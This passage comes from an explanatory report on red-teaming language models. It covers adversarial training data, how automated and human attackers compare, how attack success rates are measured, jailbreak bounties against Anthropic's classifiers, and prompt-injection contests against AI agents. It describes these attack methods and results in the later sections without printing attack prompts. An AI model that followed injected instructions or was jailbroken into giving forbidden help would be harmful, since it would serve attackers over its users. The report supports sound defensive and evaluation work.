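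Only 39% of the direct imitations had the right label, hardly more than the 33% expected by chance, yet training on them helped. TextFooler's labels were more accurate, and its examples fooled the models 94% to 98% of the time, but training on them hurt performance in the first two rounds. Sinha and colleagues call this surprising and don't have an explanation. The generator may have reproduced wording typical of each label even when that label was wrong for the passage. BERT could then have learned to use this wording, which the statement-only results suggest helps a good deal on these tests. Testing the retrained model without the passages would show how much of the gain came from this.

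The method was less successful on the hate-speech data from Learning from the Worst. Sinha and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one. Imitating the second round raised AUC on that round from 0.76 to 0.84 or 0.83, depending on the type of imitation. Guided imitation added only 0.02 on each of the next two rounds, about the size of the standard error, and direct imitation added nothing.

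With about 1,000 human examples, direct imitation raised BERT's second-round score from 32.5% to 36.5% but slightly lowered its first-round score. With 500, the second-round score fell too. Training on the imitations also lowered accuracy on SNLI and MNLI. No new writers attacked the retrained models, so the gains may be smaller against people who can adapt.

### When a single failure is too many

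Average accuracy is a poor goal for a system that must never make a certain kind of mistake. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a classifier for descriptions of injury as a simple test case. They attacked it repeatedly and trained it on the attacks that worked. The attacks came from people working unaided, people who rewrote text with the help of software, and a program that paraphrased earlier successful attacks. Training on these attacks did not make the classifier worse on ordinary examples.

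That result shows that the training did little harm to ordinary performance, unlike the rounds of Build it Break it Fix it, which greatly increased false alarms. It is weak evidence of high reliability, because an ordinary test contains few of the rare cases that matter. The researchers say that the method pushes a model to avoid catastrophic failures only if the attacks cover the possible inputs well enough. Attackers may run out of ideas before they reach that coverage.

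Random testing can put an upper bound on a classifier's failure rate, but showing that the rate is very low takes many cases. If reviewers check *n* random cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a classifier fails less than once in 100,000 cases, they would have to check about 300,000 without finding a failure.

### Choosing the mixture, the volume and the tests

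An organiser can start with ordinary examples of the same material and add every adversarial attempt with a reliable label, whether or not it fooled the opponent. In the one study that compared the options directly, training on successful attacks alone did worst on the outside tests. The right share of adversarial data is less certain. In Adversarial NLI's second comparison, a 17% share did not lower scores on ordinary tests. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, RoBERTa scored about a point lower on outside tests when about a third of its training questions were adversarial than when ordinary questions replaced them. Retraining a model costs much less than hiring writers again, so it makes sense to try several shares.

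A pilot can help the organiser decide how much to collect. At the prices Kiela and colleagues estimated, $1,000 buys 2,000 ordinary examples or 1,000 adversarial ones. The organiser could spend $1,000 on each kind, then train on a quarter, a half and all of each set and plot the model's performance at each size. How fast each curve is rising is more informative than which is higher, since ordinary data gave better results for four rounds of the twenty-round study but worse results by the end. If the ordinary curve has flattened and the adversarial one is still rising, the rest of the budget should go to adversarial collection. A pilot is even more important for a team training a general-purpose chat model, because the NLI and question-answering results above come from models such as BERT and RoBERTa, each trained for one task.

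The organiser should train each model several times before comparing scores. When BERT was trained ten times on the same successful attacks, its exact-match score on ordinary questions had a standard deviation of 10 points, so a comparison based on one run per training set could easily have ranked the wrong set first.

The tests recommended earlier apply here too: adversarial examples from reserved writers, ordinary examples about the same material, and a fresh attack with writers assigned at random. The organiser should also test on data from other sources, collected without a model in the loop. If the organiser uses some of these outside datasets to choose the training mixture, the final score should come from others.

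For tasks that pair a text with a question or statement, the organiser should also train and test a model on the question or statement alone. If it does almost as well as the model trained with the text, the latter has mostly learned from the new examples how their writers phrase things.

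## Comparing human attackers with automated red-teaming

The collections described so far relied mainly on people to find a model's mistakes. Automated red-teaming can make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few, and each attempt costs far less. But finding each distinct failure isn't always cheap, because somebody still has to check the results, and a program may find the same failure many times.

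### How the programs search

The simplest programs make small edits to an existing example. They swap a word or add some characters, keep the change if the target model's confidence in the right answer falls, and repeat. Some versions use the model's internal parameters to estimate which change would help most, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Even then, the search can be slow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known method that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token ending for a prompt (tokens are words or parts of words). The paper describes methods of this kind as still unreliable against language models.

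Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers make much larger edits than automated methods do and learn from each other's successes. This may be why, in their study, training models on small edits did little to protect them against human attackers.

Other programs use a second language model to write whole inputs. The second model writes a question, the target answers it, and a classifier scores the answer. The program can then give the second model the questions that worked, or train it with *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This approach needs only the target's answers. But if the reward depends only on success, the second model tends to repeat whatever worked, as players did in Beat the Machine.

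To prevent this, some programs also reward variety. A program might sort its attempts by subject and style, keep the most successful one in each category, and alter those to fill the empty categories. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) designed such a reward for finding a classifier's confident mistakes. They objected that Lakkaraju and colleagues' search program was rewarded as much for a near-copy of an earlier error as for a new kind of error. On a set of pet photographs, even an ideal version of that program mostly returned tabby cats near a cage.

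Bansal and Weld instead score a set of errors *S* by how well it represents all the cases that the classifier labels confidently:

value of *S* = Σ *c*(*x*) × (similarity of *x* to the nearest error in *S*)

The sum runs over every such case *x*, and *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence in its label. Suppose the cases are six photographs of cats near cages and four of cats in snow, all labelled with full confidence. Similarity is 1 between a photograph and itself, 0.9 within a group and 0 between groups. The first error from the cage group adds 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5. A plain count of errors would then treat a second cage error and a first snow error as equal, but under this score the second cage error adds only 0.1, while the first snow error adds 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7.

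### What a fair comparison needs

People and programs should attack the same version of the target, with the same settings, goals and feedback. The organisers should define what counts as a failure before anyone starts, and validators should not know which source produced an example. Each source should get the same total budget, which has to cover engineering, computing, recruitment, writers' pay and checking.

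Published results often don't share a common definition. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the term covers different quantities. In one study it examines, a new *jailbreak* (a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) scored 89%, and an older one scored 31%. The new method's score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older one's was based on a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of getting at least one.

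Chouldechova and colleagues also submitted 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who tests an attack program should also repeat the unaltered requests the same number of times, to measure how much the program adds.

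A shared judge doesn't guarantee fairness either. If an attack truly succeeds at a rate *α*, the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × *α* + (share of failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − *α*)

Suppose people and a program both succeed on half of their attempts, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each source's results. If it labels 90% of the program's successes and 30% of its failures as successes, the program will appear to succeed 60% of the time. If those figures are 76% and 16% for people, they will appear to succeed 46% of the time, and the 14-point gap will come entirely from the judge's errors. Such errors are especially likely to inflate programs' success rates, because some of their attacks produce garbled answers that automated judges misclassify as harmful.

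The choice of judge can also affect the outcome of a contest between programs. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which a code-scanning tool and human annotators both awarded points for successful attacks. Most of RedTWIZ's points came from the tool, and against one defending model the human annotators awarded none. Even so, the annotators confirmed 85 successful attacks by RedTWIZ, more than for any other attacker.

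Once validators have confirmed the failures, organisers can compare the two sources on four measures:

- The number of verified failures per dollar, preferably plotted as spending rises. A program with high starting costs may do badly at $1,000 and well at $10,000.
- Variety, measured by Bansal and Weld's method or by having coders who don't know the source sort the failures into kinds. The two sources need the same similarity measure and the same sample of ordinary inputs.
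- Naturalness. Raters can read a mixture of attacks and real users' messages and judge which ones an ordinary user might have sent. This is more important for accidental failures than for deliberate attacks, since an attacker doesn't mind looking odd.
- Transfer, the share of verified failures that also fool other models. These should include models from other developers, and each example needs several runs because chat models vary their answers.

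### An invented budget

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company has $10,000 to find failures in a chat model and can spend it on automated red-teaming or human attackers. Validators charge $4 to check each apparent error from either source.

| | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding an apparent error | $0.50 | $12.00 |
| Cost of checking it | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Apparent errors found and checked | 2,222 | 625 |
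| Share that validators confirm | 5% | 60% |
| Verified errors | 111 | 375 |
| Cost per verified error | $90 | $27 |

The program finds apparent errors at one twenty-fourth of the price human attackers do, but each verified error costs far more because validators spend most of the budget rejecting false alarms. Making the search free would barely reduce that cost, since checking alone would cost $80 per verified error.

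A cheap first check would narrow the gap. Suppose one reader charges $1 to look at each apparent error, passes all the real ones and removes 90% of the false ones. The cost per verified error would drop to about $42 for the program and about $26 for the people.

The result depends heavily on the share of apparent errors that validators confirm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people confirmed about 22% of the answers that an automated judge had called harmful. At that rate, the program would cost about $20 per verified error, less than the human attackers. The break-even rate is about 17%, so a pilot with a few hundred checked examples could show whether a program is above or below it. The company should also count distinct kinds of failure, since 111 near-copies might be less useful than ten different errors.

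### Two approaches from 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, along with cases where the chatbot repeated private text from its training data or gave out real phone numbers as its own.

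The researchers tried several ways of producing questions, from plain instructions to reinforcement learning. The most aggressive version of reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Although it had the highest success rate, it was one of the least useful methods for finding new problems. The program could also miss any harm that the classifier didn't recognise.

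In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowd workers try to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models in conversation, which produced 38,961 attacks. The workers rated their own success. They found offensive language and subtler failures, such as help with unethical but nonviolent plans. The models came in three sizes, with several kinds of safety training. Those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no clear trend.

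Workers could change direction after a surprising reply and recognise harms that nobody had built a classifier for. But people without specialist knowledge often can't tell whether dangerous technical advice is correct. Having workers hold 39,000 conversations also wouldn't be a good way to search for rare leaks of training data, which a program can detect by comparing replies with the original text.

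The two studies suggest that people and programs find different failures. They can't show which are better attackers, because the studies used different targets, definitions of failure and judges.

### People and programs against the same systems

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for automation. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform with 30 puzzles in which users try to make a language model reveal a secret or break a rule. Users could type into a chat window or write a program. Those who used any automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. All seven researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that built the platform, so they have a commercial interest in how people see this kind of testing.

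Users chose their own method, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers didn't record who had used a program, so they had to infer it, partly from the number and speed of attempts. They labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so persistence alone could put a session in that group. They admit they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

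Programs also made more attempts. The paper reports an average of 472.5 per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated average can't cover all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the platform's total. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, which is close to the platform's average, a session of 8 attempts would succeed 15% of the time and a session of 72 would succeed 77% of the time. Programs could therefore have a large advantage just from making more attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

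That is still an advantage if attempts are easy to make. On two puzzles, only users with programs succeeded, though only four people tried one of these puzzles by hand. People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for those who used programs. But as Mulla and colleagues point out, few users would bother to write a program for a puzzle they could solve in a minute.

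Nasr and colleagues found that people, counted as a group, did better than an automated attacker. They tested defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They held a contest with over 500 participants and ran a program that used a language model to alter its most promising attacks. The contest and the program had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and a defence.

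At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The program succeeded in 20 of 29 (69%), with up to 800 queries for each. But the program had only one run per scenario, whereas people had up to several hundred independent starts. A program with a 30% chance of success in one run would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs.

The comparison with individuals was much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75% of them, roughly two more scenarios than the program, and the other two people did worse than it. People had also spread their effort unevenly, and the contest's scoring rewarded short attacks.

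The contest also shows why success per attempt is a poor way to compare people with programs. On one task, 28.8% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with one. This is probably because the two versions drew different players, or because players reused tricks they had learned on the undefended version, rather than because the defence helped the attackers.

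These results conflict less than they seem to. Mulla and colleagues compared individual users and found that those who used programs did better. Nasr and colleagues' program also beat two of the three individuals it could be compared with. The crowd beat the program because only one of its members had to succeed. A company that can hire only one tester should therefore not expect the results of a public contest. Similarly, running a program once does not show its best performance.

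### What each source added

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They pooled attacks from people and programs, which makes it possible to see what the programs added. Seven experts spent 144 hours attacking four models carrying out banking tasks. One program learned short endings by reinforcement learning, and another used language-model agents to write and revise complete attacks. The programs trained on two of the four models the experts attacked, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and on two other models.

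The researchers then replayed every attack on every model. The table shows how many of the 42 banking scenarios had at least one successful attack.

| Target | Text: people | Text: people and programs | Image: people | Image: people and programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

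(The paper says that the combined results cover 45 scenarios, but for these four models its percentages fit 42.)

The programs added 15 scenarios against GPT-5.4 mini in text form, and none against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which they had never attacked directly. The programs' attacks may have transferred poorly to those two models, or worked only where people had already succeeded. The table has no column for programs alone, so it can't show what people added to the programs' results.

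The experts submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The work cost about $20,000, or $52 per successful strategy. There is no matching cost for the programs, so we can't tell which source was cheaper. The programs' separate success rates aren't comparable with the experts' result either, because that result counts a scenario as a success if any of the 386 strategies worked. By that measure, the experts succeeded in 41 of 42 scenarios. The reinforcement-learning program had a success rate of 5.6% against Claude Haiku 4.5 in text form, but on a different set of tasks.

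### Large public contests

Public contests recruit far more attackers than most organisers could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025, with 22 anonymised models and support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants saw the results immediately and could revise their attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later prompt injection contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Some strategies worked for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours and on several families of models, so these weaknesses were not specific to one system.

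The organisers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Testing one of those closed models on the published set would therefore make it look more robust than it is. Recruiting new attackers avoids this problem, and the contest is now held repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. The report comes from an AI developer that is helping to sponsor a related three-week bounty.

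Success rates in contests also depend on how hard the organisers make the tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day event with 217 active participants. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last one. An overall success rate for that event would mostly reflect the mix of tasks. Contests like this rarely exclude automated attacks, so "human" results may include some.

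### Anthropic's challenges to its own classifiers

Anthropic has used several bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' messages to a chat model and the model's replies. They are meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

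Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer requests. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% worked on the unprotected model and 4.4% on the protected one. In February 2025 the company opened a public demonstration with eight levels. Over about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

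The automated test estimated how often known kinds of attack would work. The public challenge tested whether a determined person could get past the whole system, which may be possible even when the automated test finds a low success rate.

The results of the two bounties, "nobody" and "one", are also more consistent than they might seem. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 44% of 3,000-hour tests. The prototype's clean record is therefore weak evidence that it was harder to beat than its successor, even before accounting for the differences in the tasks.

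In May 2025 Anthropic began another bounty on an updated version, with rewards of up to $25,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a redesigned system that needs much less computing and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the public demonstration, a test of that length would still find none 63% of the time, so the result alone doesn't show that the new system is stronger. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own product. An outside comparison would need to randomly assign attackers to the old or new version under the same rules.

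### Letting people lead and programs multiply

An organiser can use both people and programs. People can look for new kinds of failure, and a program can then produce variations on each kind that validators have confirmed. Results from Nasr and colleagues suggest this division of work. Their search program tried many known strategies, but they noticed no completely new ones among its attacks.

Concentrating a program on confirmed weaknesses could also reduce false alarms. If doing so raised the confirmed share in the invented budget from 5% to 40%, the program's cost per verified error would fall from $90 to about $11. The initial human work would add to that cost, but one good idea could support hundreds of variations. Imitations of human attacks have also been useful as training data, as described earlier.

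In Crucible, users who combined manual and automated sessions on the same puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only programs. Many users probably turned to a program because they had failed by hand, so the mixed group would have faced harder puzzles. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that manual work made the programs less effective.

In a practical schedule, people would first work without suggestions from the program, so that its usual patterns don't narrow their search. Validators would check their finds and coders would sort them into kinds. The program would then generate variations, and validators would check a sample from each kind before the organiser paid for more. In the next round, people would see which kinds the program had already covered and earn more for finding others. The organiser should record each example's origin. All variations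 on one idea should go into either the training set or the test set, as should all examples from a single writer.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement, not replace it, and compares red-teaming with content moderation, where automation has also changed people's work. For example, a program could take over the repetitive rewording of abusive messages. But validators would still have to read the results, and a program that produces thousands of them could easily make that work worse. A daily limit on how many messages each person reads would be as important as the limits on writing.

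Programs are most useful when a computer can check success exactly. In the banking tests used by Zhang and colleagues, a computer could check whether an agent had carried out the attacker's transaction, so nobody had to interpret the agent's answer. If the invented company had such a check at negligible cost, it would spend $10 per verified error using the program, down from $90, compared with the $20 it would pay people. Programs are also good for finding leaked training text, testing many small variations, and repeatedly testing a system that changes often.

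People are a better choice when a failure depends on context or on a disputed rule, as with mockery and other implied hate. They are also a better choice when the examples need to resemble what real users write, and they are needed when nobody yet knows what kind of failure to look for. A company that updates its filter every month could run an automated attack on each version, then pay people to attack the versions that the automated attack can no longer beat.
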